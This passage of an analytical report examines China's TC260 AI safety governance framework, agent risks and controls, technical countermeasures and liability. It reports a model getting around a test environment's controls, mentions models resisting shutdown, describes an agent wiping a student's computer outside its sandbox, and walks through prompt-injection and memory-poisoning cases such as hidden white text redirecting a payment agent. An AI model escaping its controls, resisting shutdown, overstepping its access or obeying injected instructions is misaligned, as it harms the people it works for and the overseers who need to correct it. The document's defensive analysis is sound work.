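It is uncertain how much these experts influence policy. Geopolitechs wrote of the 2025 debate that many academic discussions seemed to have little effect on policymaking. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions in November 2025 barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. Xi's call for human control in July 2026 shows that the subject has since reached the top of the government, though not that he accepts the experts' proposals.

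The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. This fits the Chinese statements fairly well. Even Zhou, who takes the threat to human survival seriously, wants a legal power to suspend particular technologies and has not called for a general halt to advanced AI.

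### Telling concern from wording

Chinese officials repeat approved phrases, so the number of documents containing "under human control" is weak evidence that they are concerned about losing control of AI. Decisions that involve a sacrifice would be better evidence. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, according to The Standard, so the government can hold back products. But China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control political content, so the delay is also weak evidence of concern about loss of control. If officials held back a profitable model because it had resisted shutdown in a test, that would be strong evidence of such concern.

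The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found in a November 2025 report that foreign AI evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The newsletter also reports that TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for AI incidents a week after version 2.0, and that the guide did not explicitly address frontier risks. The omission is surprising because preventing loss of control had just become one of the framework's five principles. TC260 may have thought ordinary incidents were more urgent.

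TC260's later work on agents is slightly more evidence that it takes loss of control seriously. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that deals mainly with everyday failures but also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Regulators could learn more from test results over time. In May 2026, AI Safety in China summarised Concordia AI's monitoring of advanced models under a headline saying that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If Chinese officials required developers to correct such a trend, it would be much stronger evidence of concern than another principle.

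Officials should also apply the same standard to Chinese and foreign models. The Ministry of State Security used the Hugging Face incident to criticise closed models, whose operation outsiders can't see, and warned people against foreign AI tools of unknown origin. Its advice to users was mostly about protecting personal data, avoiding false information and keeping state secrets out of online tools. It also advised giving AI as few permissions as possible, which would help to contain a model that broke its rules, but the rest of the advice would do little to contain one.

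The same problem later arose with a Chinese model in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. If a Chinese official discussed that case as openly as the American one, it would be good evidence that the concern is about the behaviour and not just about a rival's products. TC260's box comes close to such evidence, because it describes this behaviour as a general flaw of models and doesn't blame any country.

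Money and law would provide further evidence. The draft export controls of October 2026 cover AI that is good at escaping from sandboxes, so officials are prepared to restrict trade over this ability. An export ban would keep such a model from foreign users, but it wouldn't make the model safer for its developer in China. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard, which could apply at home. Its value as evidence will depend on the tests it requires, especially whether a developer has to show that a model can still be stopped when it is trying to avoid shutdown.

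## Rules for AI agents

An agent can do damage by obeying someone it should have ignored, even if it never resists its operators. Wei Tao, head of technical security at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, said at a computing congress in 2026 that agents are clever but naive and very easy to mislead, and that he never worries about how bad they are. China Youth Daily reported his remarks in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (2026).

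### Four agent risks

The first agent risk that TC260 lists in version 3.0 is the abuse of identity and permissions. An attacker may steal an agent's login details or impersonate the agent, or its owner may have given it more access than it needs. A guide by Chinese lawyers on the legal website Mondaq gives the example of an administrator's agent that keeps a login credential in its memory, which an ordinary user persuades the agent to use to create an unauthorised account.

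The second risk concerns reasoning and planning. An agent may misunderstand a request or drift from the task, or an outsider may hijack its goal. According to China Youth Daily, Xu Ke of Tsinghua University described a case with no attacker. His student asked an agent to reproduce a software flaw in an isolated test environment. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and wiped all the data. It could do this only because it had access to that computer, so loose permissions made the planning error much worse.

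The third risk is that someone takes over a tool the agent uses, plants instructions in it or contaminates the information it returns. Mondaq describes a malicious server that poses as an ordinary email tool and secretly copies messages to an attacker. The agent would have little sign of the attack because its emails still arrive.

The fourth risk concerns memory. An agent keeps a short-term record of its current task and often a long-term one too. TC260 warns that either may contain information it shouldn't, become distorted or contaminated, or be vulnerable to theft. In another of the lawyers' examples, an attacker repeatedly feeds an AI travel agent false ticket prices, and the agent later approves bookings at the wrong price. Such an attack is hard to trace because of the delay.

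TC260 is also considering a standard on how agents process data. According to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026), the standard would apply the same security requirements to summaries and memory entries as to the original data. For example, a patient's diagnosis would keep the same protection after an agent summarized it in a note.

### An agent's life under Appendix 2

The "Agentic AI risk management framework" in Appendix 2 takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, more than the other two appendices combined. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system that covers hiring, delegation, approval and departure. *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, lists the stages that version 3.0 covers for agents: design, deployment, instructions, planning, tool calls, memory, output and deactivation. OhmyNews describes the individual steps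 in a single sentence, which is good evidence that the appendix includes them but not of their exact terms.

Each agent receives a unique identity at the start. The second part of the Mondaq guide, *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, advises companies to record which user or department an agent acts for and not to let several agents share a powerful account. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Minding the Agent* (2026) gives an example of the risk, in which hidden instructions lead an invoice agent to make fraudulent payments from a shared account, with no clear record of who did what.

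The agent then gets "least privilege", meaning only the access its task requires. The lawyers would also have each permission expire when the job is done. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions must stay within those of the first, according to 虎嗅网. Without this rule, a purchasing agent that isn't allowed to see salaries could get them by asking the personnel department's agent.

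High-risk operations require human approval. OhmyNews doesn't report which operations count as high-risk, but the lawyers' examples include payments, data deletion, bulk exports and permission changes. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also asks for approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. The data-processing standard that SESEC describes would require two people to verify some operations.

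The evidence that the appendix includes monitoring as a step is weaker, because OhmyNews doesn't mention it. But TC260 calls for technical monitoring and early warning in the framework's fifth principle. A company could watch for unusual tool calls, large amounts of data leaving its systems and attempts to exceed permissions, all on the lawyers' list of indicators.

When the company retires an agent, it must withdraw the agent's credentials and shut down any processes still running. It must do both because a program that has already logged in may keep working for a while after the company cancels its password. An abandoned agent also attracts attackers because nobody is likely to be watching it. 央广网 confirms that version 3.0 asks companies to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, including its retirement.

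### The opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026, four months before version 3.0, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementing opinions on the regulated use and innovative development of agents. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026), a report in the state science newspaper 科技日报, lists the three bodies. The opinions are the first in China devoted to agents, but Mondaq's lawyers describe them as a policy document.

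The Standard reports that the opinions list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Including recovery is sensible because some errors will get past the other defences. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, for example, the company needs a way to get its money back.

Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say. 虎嗅网 adds that an agent's actions must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

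Mondaq's lawyers conclude that an agent needs the consent of both the user and the platform. They base this on a case at the Guangzhou Internet Court about software that could read and control other apps on a user's device. The court ordered the defendant to stop offering the software and to stop bypassing a chat platform's technical controls. The order was interim, so a final judgment could still differ.

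Accounts of the opinions differ on how strict they are. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that high-risk sectors such as healthcare will face mandatory standards, filing with the government and product recalls, while low-risk sectors regulate themselves. A blog translation, *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026), uses softer wording on standards, saying the government will "support the development of mandatory standards" in healthcare, transport, media and public safety. If the translation is right, the mandatory standards for hospitals still have to be written.

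City News Service also reports a target of 70 percent adoption of agents across major industries by 2027. The government therefore wants companies to adopt agents quickly while many detailed controls are still in preparation.

### Identity codes and the mandatory standard

One part of the system, GB/Z 185-2026, is already in use. It is a set of national guidance documents that help agents from different companies find each other and work together. 科技日报 reports that the China Electronics Standardization Institute led the work, which had more than 30 participants, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. The newspaper reports eight documents and the Hong Kong news service etnet reports seven, but both list the same seven subjects, from overall architecture to tool use.

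The documents include an identity code for each agent, which etnet calls a traceable "digital ID card". The organisers of a meeting in Beijing on 21 July 2026 issued the first 2,000 or so codes. According to an earlier etnet report, China's market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory when the time is right, and to speed up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between agents.

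An identity code helps investigators find out which agent acted, but it doesn't show that the agent was allowed to act. For example, a purchasing agent with a valid code can still pay the wrong person. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about credentials, which may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

The mandatory standard now in preparation is called "Basic security requirements for agent applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求). 新华网's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) reports that the Standardization Administration of China approved the project in July 2026 under plan number 20263116-Q-252. The CAC is in charge of the project, and China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC lead the drafting.

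The standard has been approved as a project and drafting has begun, but no later formal stage has been reported. It is meant to turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, as a basis for supervision and market access. 新华网 mentions information leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the user's intention, which are close to TC260's four agent risks. The standard concentrates on products and services for the public, so it may not cover an agent that a company builds for its own purchasing department.

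TC260 has also drafted a practice guide on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). The consultation on the draft lasted two weeks, from 29 July to 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice* (2026).

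### A payment to the wrong supplier

A bicycle maker uses an agent to order and pay for parts. The company owes a regular supplier 80,000 yuan for brake cables, and the agent goes online to check the delivery date. On one web page, an attacker has put white text on a white background, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. A person wouldn't see the text, but the agent reads it and prepares to pay the attacker.

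In TC260's terms, contaminated information from a tool has hijacked the agent's plan. If the agent saves the account number, its memory is contaminated too, and next month's payment may go to the same account.

Least privilege should stop the payment. The company can restrict payments to accounts on a supplier register that the agent can read but not edit. The payment system will then reject the new account, even if the agent has classified it as correct.

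Just telling the agent never to pay an unfamiliar account would be a much weaker safeguard. Another guide on Mondaq, *如何在AI智能体的部署中针对高风险动作设置审批节点*, explains that an agent may lose track of such an instruction during a long task, confuse it with other text or follow a malicious instruction instead. The transfer would then go through if the payment tool accepts the account. 虎嗅网 therefore recommends a control layer outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs.

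Real suppliers sometimes change banks, so somebody has to be able to update the register. The agent might pass on the false details as an ordinary change request, and the company then depends on human approval. The clerk who handles the request should ring the supplier on the number already on file rather than rely on the agent's explanation, which would only repeat what the attacker wrote.

| Control | Effect on the false payment |
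|---|---|
| Unique identity | Doesn't stop it, because the agent is genuine, but shows later which agent prepared it |
| Least privilege | Blocks payment to any account outside the register |
| Human approval | Stops a false change to the register if the clerk checks with the supplier |
| Monitoring | Can flag a first payment to a new account, perhaps too late to recover the money |
| Withdrawal of credentials | No effect on this payment, but removes access that someone could misuse after the agent's retirement |

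### When approval becomes a routine click

The guide on approvals recommends that agents not complete payments or purchases entirely by themselves. The department that placed the order should check first, then the finance department, and then a manager if the sum is large. The guide also warns that too many approvals tire people and lead them to click mechanically.

If the agent sends the clerk 200 payments a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, she needs ten hours, so she will approve most of them unread. If the register handles ordinary payments and leaves her only four changes of bank details to check each day, she needs 12 minutes.

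If she approves the false change out of habit, the attacker's account goes on the register. Least privilege then no longer blocks payments to it, so this payment and later ones to the supplier will go there. Monitoring may also miss them because the account looks approved. A second approver adds little if each assumes that the other has checked. The company could still claim that a human had the final say, as the May opinions call for.

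IMDA asks organisations to audit human oversight regularly to make sure it still works, as does the second part of the lawyers' guide. The lawyers also suggest tracking how often people refuse an agent's requests. If the clerk has approved the last 5,000 without a refusal, either the agent makes very few mistakes or she isn't checking. The company could test this by occasionally sending her a deliberately false change.

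Yu Rui, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told the congress that an agent can't bear legal responsibility, which falls on the people, organisations and platforms behind it. In the bicycle maker's case, the clerk's name would be in the approval log, although her employer gave her ten hours of checks to do in a day.

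## The technical countermeasures

Since version 1.0, TC260's method has been to name a risk, give technical measures against it, and add governance measures to support them. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 calls this sequence the framework's core logic. The English text on technical measures has grown from about four pages in version 1.0 to about twelve in version 3.0, which has a separate list for each class of risk.

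TC260 listed 26 risks and 21 technical measures in version 1.0 and matched them by number in a table at the end. The table below shows selected pairs from the three editions. For agents, it pairs a risk from version 3.0 with steps from that edition's agent appendix.

| Risk | Class | Technical measure | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor explainability | Inherent | Explain the system's structure, reasoning and output | 1.0 |
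| Adversarial attack | Inherent | Follow secure development standards and make the model more robust | 1.0 |
| Improper or poisoned training data | Inherent | Use accurate, diverse data from lawful sources and filter out the rest | 1.0 |
| Weak computing infrastructure | Inherent | Build and run computing platforms safely, without interruptions | 1.0 |
| Staff entering confidential data | Application | Control the output of sensitive data | 1.0 |
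| Help with crime | Application | Limit the service to the user's actual needs and remove features open to abuse | 1.0 |
| Cognitive warfare | Application | Develop tools that detect AI-generated content | 1.0 |
| Flaws inherited from open models | Application in 1.0 | Strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread | 2.0 |
| Disruption of jobs and social order | Application in 1.0, derivative since 2.0 | Check data and output for discrimination; prepare emergency controls in key sectors | 1.0 |
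| Loss of human control | Derivative | Circuit breakers and one-click control | 2.0 |
| Misuse of an agent's permissions | Application | Unique identity, least privilege and human approval | 3.0 |

Some of the countermeasures in version 1.0 don't fit the risks they are paired with. TC260 pairs job losses with checking models for discrimination, which does little for people who lose their jobs. The measure against staff leaks controls the system's output, but the leak happens when an employee types something in. Failures in medicine and transport are paired with tracing the end use of AI to prevent weapons manufacture. The framework lists labels on AI output among the measures against software defects and backdoors, and it pairs the risk of mistaking AI output for human work with a measure against tampering.

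Some of these may be errors in matching the numbers. They could lead a company that uses the closing table as a checklist to install the wrong safeguard and believe it had dealt with the risk.

### Measures an auditor can check

A measure is easiest to check when it leaves a record or when someone else can repeat it. Data provenance checks, which establish where training data came from, leave a record because the developer notes each file's source, date and licence, along with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single letter in the file changes the hash. An auditor can pick 500 files at random and ask for their records.

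In version 3.0, TC260 lists the failure to record training data as an inherent risk. But a good record shows only that a file is the one the developer collected. If a website already contained a false medical claim when the developer collected it, the file containing that claim will still have a valid hash.

Supply-chain checks apply the same idea to hardware and software. A company lists the chips, code libraries, plug-ins and tools that its system uses, compares the list with databases of known flaws, and installs repairs. Version 1.0 already called for tracking and repairing flaws, and Geopolitechs reports that version 2.0 includes checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment. An auditor can see whether the list is complete and when the company made each repair. However, these checks will miss a backdoor that nobody has discovered, because it won't be in any database.

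Labelling lets people or software identify AI-generated content. Version 1.0 called for standards on explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is one people can see, such as a caption under a picture. Software reads an implicit label from information attached to the file or from a watermark in the content.

One way to watermark text is to divide the vocabulary in half with a secret key, changing the division at every word, and make the model favour one half. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words. A text with 150 would be seven standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the favoured words. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. An auditor can therefore confirm that a service adds labels, but not that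 the labels will survive.

Version rollback means going back to an earlier version of a system when a new one fails. Version 1.0 of the framework already recommended it for commercial products, although Geopolitechs gives it as an example of the greater detail in Version 2.0. A company has to keep the old model together with its data and settings, because the old model may not work with the new database. An auditor can ask staff to restore last month's version and time them. Rollback doesn't reverse anything the faulty version has already done, such as sending a payment.

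An auditor can also check fairly easily whether weapons data was excluded from training, by searching the data for listed terms, and whether a circuit breaker was fitted, by tripping it on purpose.

### Measures that need a number

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to inputs that an attacker has altered. Suppose a model reads road signs. Engineers look for the small change to a picture of a stop sign that causes the biggest error, then train the model to recognise the altered picture correctly. They repeat this with many pictures. In mathematical terms, they look for the parameters θ that achieve

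min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>‖δ‖ ≤ ε</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is the picture, y the correct answer, δ the attacker's change, f<sub>θ</sub> the model, L the size of its error and E the average. The inner part finds the worst change the attacker can make, and the outer part reduces the average error under such attacks. The limit ε sets how large a change the engineers prepare for. If ε covers only a few faint dots, the model may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the sign.

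Version 1.0 called only for better robustness, while the technical steps in version 2.0 include adversarial training, according to Geopolitechs. Naming the method is an improvement because an auditor then knows what to look for. But the auditor also needs to know which changes the model must withstand and how often it may fail.

Output filtering has a similar problem. A filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter catches 99% of the harmful ones but also blocks 1% of the others. It stops 990 harmful answers, lets 10 through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. A stricter setting would catch more harmful answers but would also block more harmless ones.

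Version 1.0 calls for safeguards on sensitive output but sets no limit on how often they may miss harmful answers or block harmless ones. If regulators punish a company only for harmful answers, it has a good reason to block too much, especially on political subjects.

Explainability methods are meant to show why a model gave an answer. A simple one is to cover part of the input and see whether the result changes. If a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays changes its diagnosis when engineers cover the hospital's name in the corner, it was probably basing the diagnosis on the hospital rather than the lungs.

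In version 1.0, TC260 asked for a "clear explanation" but didn't specify who should find it clear. A radiologist may want to see the relevant part of the image, while a patient wants reasons in words. An explanation can also sound convincing and be wrong. One useful test would measure how often the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

In red-team testing, people act as attackers and look for ways to make a system fail. Version 1.0 recommends regular safety tests, by hand or by machine, with clear rules and a detailed report. An auditor reading the report still has to decide how much a good result means. If 300 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such attacks would succeed. But real attackers keep trying until something works and then share it, rather than choosing at random, so the testers'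 skill and time matter as much as the number of attacks.

### Measures that restate the goal

Some measures are so vague that an auditor would have almost nothing to check. For example, Version 1.0 says that explainability "should be constantly improved" and that the capacity to run computing platforms safely should grow. These aims are reasonable, but the measures don't specify what an engineer should do.

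The same is true of version 2.0's countermeasure for flaws inherited from open models, which is that the assessment of how such flaws spread "should be strengthened" (quoted by Sheehan and Singer). A company that tested a downloaded model once last year could comply by testing it twice this year, even if both tests missed the flaw.

A short, checkable version could require a company to run the same attacks on the original model and on its own adapted version, record any flaw that appears in both, and report it to the original developer. TC260 would still have to choose the attacks, but an auditor could at least ask for the results.

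### Assessment and shared information

The governance measures are meant to provide some of the missing evidence. In version 1.0, TC260 proposed a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reached "a certain threshold", which it did not specify. Version 2.0 called for an AI safety assessment system. Sheehan and Singer consider this one of its most notable recommendations, but warn that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere and that China's testing for frontier risks lags behind America's.

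The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also writes in its January 2026 report that defences for AI are still at an exploratory stage and that testing is harder than in ordinary cybersecurity. Wang Zhiwei's list of missing routine tests covers the problems that provenance checks, supply-chain checks and output filters are meant to address, so even some of the more concrete measures lack regular professional testing.

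The three-layer system that Li Yangchun described would let outsiders verify a company's own results. According to a Reuters report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. A monitor working there every day might learn that engineers had discarded a bad result, but an outside tester who receives the finished model and a report would probably miss this. The spot checks would therefore need access to test records as well as to the model.

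Version 1.0 calls for a system for reporting and sharing risks, along with emergency plans and drills. Geopolitechs lists shared risk databases among the measures in Version 2.0. Sharing this information helps when several organizations have the same flaw. For example, if one hospital reports a backdoor in a common software library, others that use the library can remove it before anyone exploits it.

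Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told 央广网 that industry bodies could pass on incident notices, publish collections of cases and bring users and security firms together to write standards. An industry body may hear about problems that a company would hesitate to report to its regulator. But companies have little reason to disclose embarrassing failures unless they are required to or receive some protection for doing so.

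### The regulatory sandbox

Version 3.0 has a separate section on a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox, meaning supervised product trials rather than the isolated environment engineers use to test a model. OhmyNews mentions entry standards and exemptions from liability but doesn't give their terms.

Vietnam's binding rules show how much a sandbox has to specify. According to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox*, a decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 requires a certificate for each trial. The certificate must state the trial's area, duration, scale and limits, the safety and data requirements, and any exemptions from other rules. It must also specify who reports what, and when officials may stop the trial. Passing doesn't automatically give a company the right to sell its product, and taking part doesn't free it from all liability.

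Suppose a Chinese city lets a company test 20 delivery robots on four streets for three months. The company could count how often a robot blocks a wheelchair or brakes too late, and regulators could use the figures to set a limit for later products. A sandbox like this would help with measures that need a numerical limit, but only if the company has to hand over all its results, including the bad ones, and everyone knows in advance who pays when a robot injures a pedestrian.

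The trial would reveal less about rare accidents. Twenty robots might drive for three months without a serious injury even if a fleet of 20,000 would cause several a week.

### Can standards supply the detail?

Commentators have praised each revision for being more practical. In 2025, Geopolitechs described version 1.0 as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual, and China Daily described a shift from a static list of risks to a method for the full life cycle. A year later, OhmyNews compared version 1.0 to a map and version 2.0 to its legend, and called only version 3.0 a manual. The framework has become more detailed, but this does not necessarily make its instructions easier to test.

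The best reply to the criticism that the framework is vague is that test procedures belong in more specific documents. Sheehan and Singer argue that Chinese policymakers are relying on technical standards and model evaluations, which they can revise quickly and develop with engineers. The framework can then cover hospitals, banks and robot factories in general terms, with standards and sector rules setting the tests for each.

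Labelling supports this reply, because TC260 turned a general request into working standards within about a year. The data measures in Version 1.0 are also fairly concrete, since several refer to rules on personal information, cross-border data and export controls that companies must follow anyway.

But labelling is an easy case, because engineers know how to attach a label and check that it is there. Nobody has an agreed measure of how well an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, or a test that finds every flaw a product might inherit from a downloaded model. A standards committee can still choose a procedure and a pass mark for these, but a company could pass and still have an unsafe product. The reply is therefore convincing where a method exists and TC260 has merely left it out, but much weaker where researchers have yet to find one.

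The missing detail already matters because officials don't have to wait for the standards. Wen Yuheng said in the interview on 杭州网 that regulators can use the framework as a ruler to measure companies, even though it isn't mandatory. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether a company had restored an earlier version of its model. But if they had to decide whether it had "strengthened" its assessment of an open model, one might accept a two-page memo that the other would reject.

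## What developers, service providers and users are asked to do

The framework ends with safety guidelines, in which TC260 advises particular groups on what precautions to take. The guidelines have grown from under six pages in version 1.0 to about fourteen in the English text of version 3.0.

### Four roles in version 1.0

TC260 wrote 35 guidelines for version 1.0: ten for developers, ten for service providers, nine for users in key sectors and six for the general public.

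Under the framework, developers should review the ethics of a project, listen to public opinion, secure the training environment and check the model for bias. Before release, they should judge whether the product is ready to meet the legal requirements of the market where they plan to sell it. They should also warn providers and users about unsuitable uses, and handle user data properly when they withdraw a product.

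Service providers should publish what a product can and can't do, and explain this in the contract in language users can understand. They should monitor risks in real time, keep a minimum level of service running during a fault or an attack, and promptly report incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities. They should also review the developers' statements of responsibility, so that responsibility can be traced back to every model in the product.

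Users in key sectors include government departments, operators of critical information infrastructure, and organisations whose work directly affects public safety or health. They should assess and grade the risks of an application, audit it regularly, limit its access to data and keep backups. They should also record when people reject the AI's decisions and analyse why. If there is an accident, they should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods.

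The framework asks the general public to choose reputable providers, read the terms, set realistic expectations and avoid entering sensitive information unnecessarily. It also asks them to avoid products with poor privacy practices, watch for cyberattacks and protect children from addiction.

### From roles to stages

Since version 2.0, TC260 has arranged the guidelines by stage. The four headings in version 3.0 are research and development, building and deployment, operation and management, and access and use. This arrangement suits companies that have several roles, but a heading such as "operation and management" doesn't show whether the company hosting a system or its customer should act.

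Geopolitechs contrasts the general advice in version 1.0 with more than 30 measures in version 2.0. Version 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, so any improvement must be in how detailed the newer measures are. The table compares Geopolitechs' examples with the most similar guidelines in version 1.0.

| Stage | Example from version 2.0 | Nearest guideline in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Be able to return to an earlier version | The same, for commercial products |
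| Building and deployment | Check third-party tools for vulnerabilities | Users in key sectors should improve supply-chain security |
| Operation | Keep logs and watermark output | Providers should monitor risks in real time |
| Use | Avoid entering sensitive data or overusing AI | Avoid sensitive data; prevent excessive use by children |

The clearest additions are the tool checks, logging and watermarking. TC260 had already called for labels on AI output in version 1.0, but listed them among the countermeasures rather than the guidelines. A useful log records the time, the model version, the input and the output, so that an investigator can later reconstruct what happened, including which version of the model gave a customer a bad answer.

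The duties for agents are the best-documented additions in version 3.0. According to 央广网, companies also need internal rules and emergency procedures for detecting, locating and dealing with problems. In the television interview with Wen Yuheng, carried by the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, the interviewer said version 3.0 sets red lines for downloading and using open-source models but didn't name the prohibited acts.

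TC260's separate guide to emergency response for generative AI services is more precise about incident reporting. The guide has four levels of incident, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A provider should immediately report incidents above the lowest level, such as a large data leak, if five occur within 24 hours, if more than 10,000 users are affected, or if the social effects may be harmful. A separate CAC regulation gives most network operators four hours to report a larger cybersecurity incident.

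### A bank, a contractor and a clerk

Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old loan files to recommend whether to lend to small businesses. A contractor runs the model on its servers. A clerk reads each recommendation and usually follows it.

Under Version 1.0, the bank is a developer because it trains the model further, and a large bank would probably also count as a user in a key sector. The contractor is closest to a service provider, but it can't tell the clerk how accurate the recommendations are unless the bank shares its test results.

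The stages make it easier to divide the work. The table shows one reasonable division, based on who is able to perform each duty.

| Stage | Duty | Who should perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Document the original training data and known flaws | Original developer |
| Research and development | Check the loan files and test the fine-tuned model for bias | Bank |
| Research and development | Keep earlier versions of the fine-tuned model | Bank, with the contractor able to restore them |
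| Building and deployment | Grade the risk of the application | Bank |
| Building and deployment | Check the hosting software and third-party tools | Contractor |
| Operation | Keep logs and watch for faults | Contractor, with full access for the bank |
| Operation | Report incidents | Contractor to the bank; both to the authorities where the rules require it |
| Use | Keep customers' data out of other AI tools; question odd recommendations | Clerk |
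| Use | Analyse rejected recommendations; keep staff who can decide without the model | Bank |

The clerk can catch an obvious mistake, such as a recommendation that confuses two companies, but she can't be expected to notice a small bias. Suppose the model recommends refusing 12% of rural businesses but only 10% of urban ones with similar finances. If she handles 50 rural applications a month, she will see about six refusals instead of five, which could easily be chance. Across 10,000 rural applications, the bank would see 1,200 refusals instead of 1,000, so the bank should look for the bias.

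Suppose that the bias came from the original model. A year later the model's developer discovers the flaw and publishes a corrected version. The developer may not know that the bank uses the model, so nobody warns the bank. Even if the bank learns about the corrected version, it can't simply install it, because its fine-tuning changed the parameters of the old one. It has to fine-tune the new model and repeat its tests.

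Rollback doesn't help either, because every earlier version the bank has kept comes from the same flawed model. The contractor can switch the assistant off but can't repair it. The bank's best immediate response is to let its staff decide on loans without the model.

The chain of responsibility has the same gap. The bank can trace the flaw to the original developer, but there may be nobody who must fix it, because open-source licences commonly provide software "as is", without a warranty.

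An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to do this for large-scale risks. If a model matches the strongest open-weight models but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek will test it without its guardrails before publishing the weights, and will consider releasing it in stages. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient margin of safety.

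However, the policy deals with systemic dangers and allows the release of models less capable than the strongest open-weight ones. It would probably do nothing about a small bias against rural borrowers, which the bank would still have to find itself.

### What responsibility means without penalties

The framework mostly uses "responsibility" to mean a task that somebody should perform. 央广网 reports that version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility, while government departments concentrate on rules, standards and monitoring. If a bank wrongly refuses a business, this division gives officials a reason to question the bank first, but it doesn't give the business a right to compensation.

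A court could give some of these tasks legal weight. In *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), China's Supreme People's Court told judges to base liability for harm from AI on fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider the setting, the AI's autonomy, the precautions that developers and providers took, how far a user could foresee and control the harm, and the differences in control between open and closed models.

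If the bank had ignored published advice to test for bias, it would have more difficulty arguing that it had been careful, although a judge wouldn't have to treat the framework as the standard of care. The original developer would be in a stronger position because it lost control of the model after the download. The Supreme People's Court also allows some relief from liability for people who provide code modules free of charge and disclose the modules' functions and safety risks. It is uncertain whether judges would extend this to model weights.

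Contracts are the most direct way for the bank to turn the guidelines into obligations. It can require the contractor to keep logs for three years, repair known vulnerabilities within a week and help investigate complaints. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（四）*, an article about robots from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, recommends that buyers of a model confirm its exact version, permitted uses and known limits. It also recommends contract terms on data sent back to the supplier, notice of updates and help after an incident.

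The bank can't negotiate these terms if it only downloads the model. It could pay the original developer or another company for support, which would provide part of what is missing but remove some of the cost advantage of a free model. Han Kun's lawyers add that a contract can't remove duties the law places on either party. Even if the bank made the contractor responsible for bias testing, the bank could still be liable to the businesses it refused.

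Procurement could have a similar effect. A state-owned bank might require every bidder to demonstrate a rollback and list its third-party tools. A supplier that couldn't do so would lose the contract, even if no regulator fined it. The government's May 2026 policy on agents encourages state procurement in fields including financial risk control, according to City News Service. Buyers could write safety requirements into those tenders if they chose to.

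Filing with the CAC is a stronger requirement, and it applies to companies that offer generative AI to the public. The clerk's assistant is an internal tool, so it probably wouldn't need a filing, though a version for the bank's customers might. Han Kun's lawyers warn that a model's filing doesn't prove that a product built on it complies with the rules, because the filing may cover a different version, function or set of test conditions. The bank's fine-tuning makes such a difference likely, so the bank can't rely on the original developer's filing.

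Even formal requirements may have limited effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures in the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

Wen Yuheng says in the interview on 华侨网 that consumers will also trust a company more if it follows the guidelines voluntarily. This is plausible for visible measures such as labels and clear warnings, but less convincing for logs and bias tests, which customers can't see. A bank could earn much of the same trust by advertising its good intentions, unless an outsider checked its claims.

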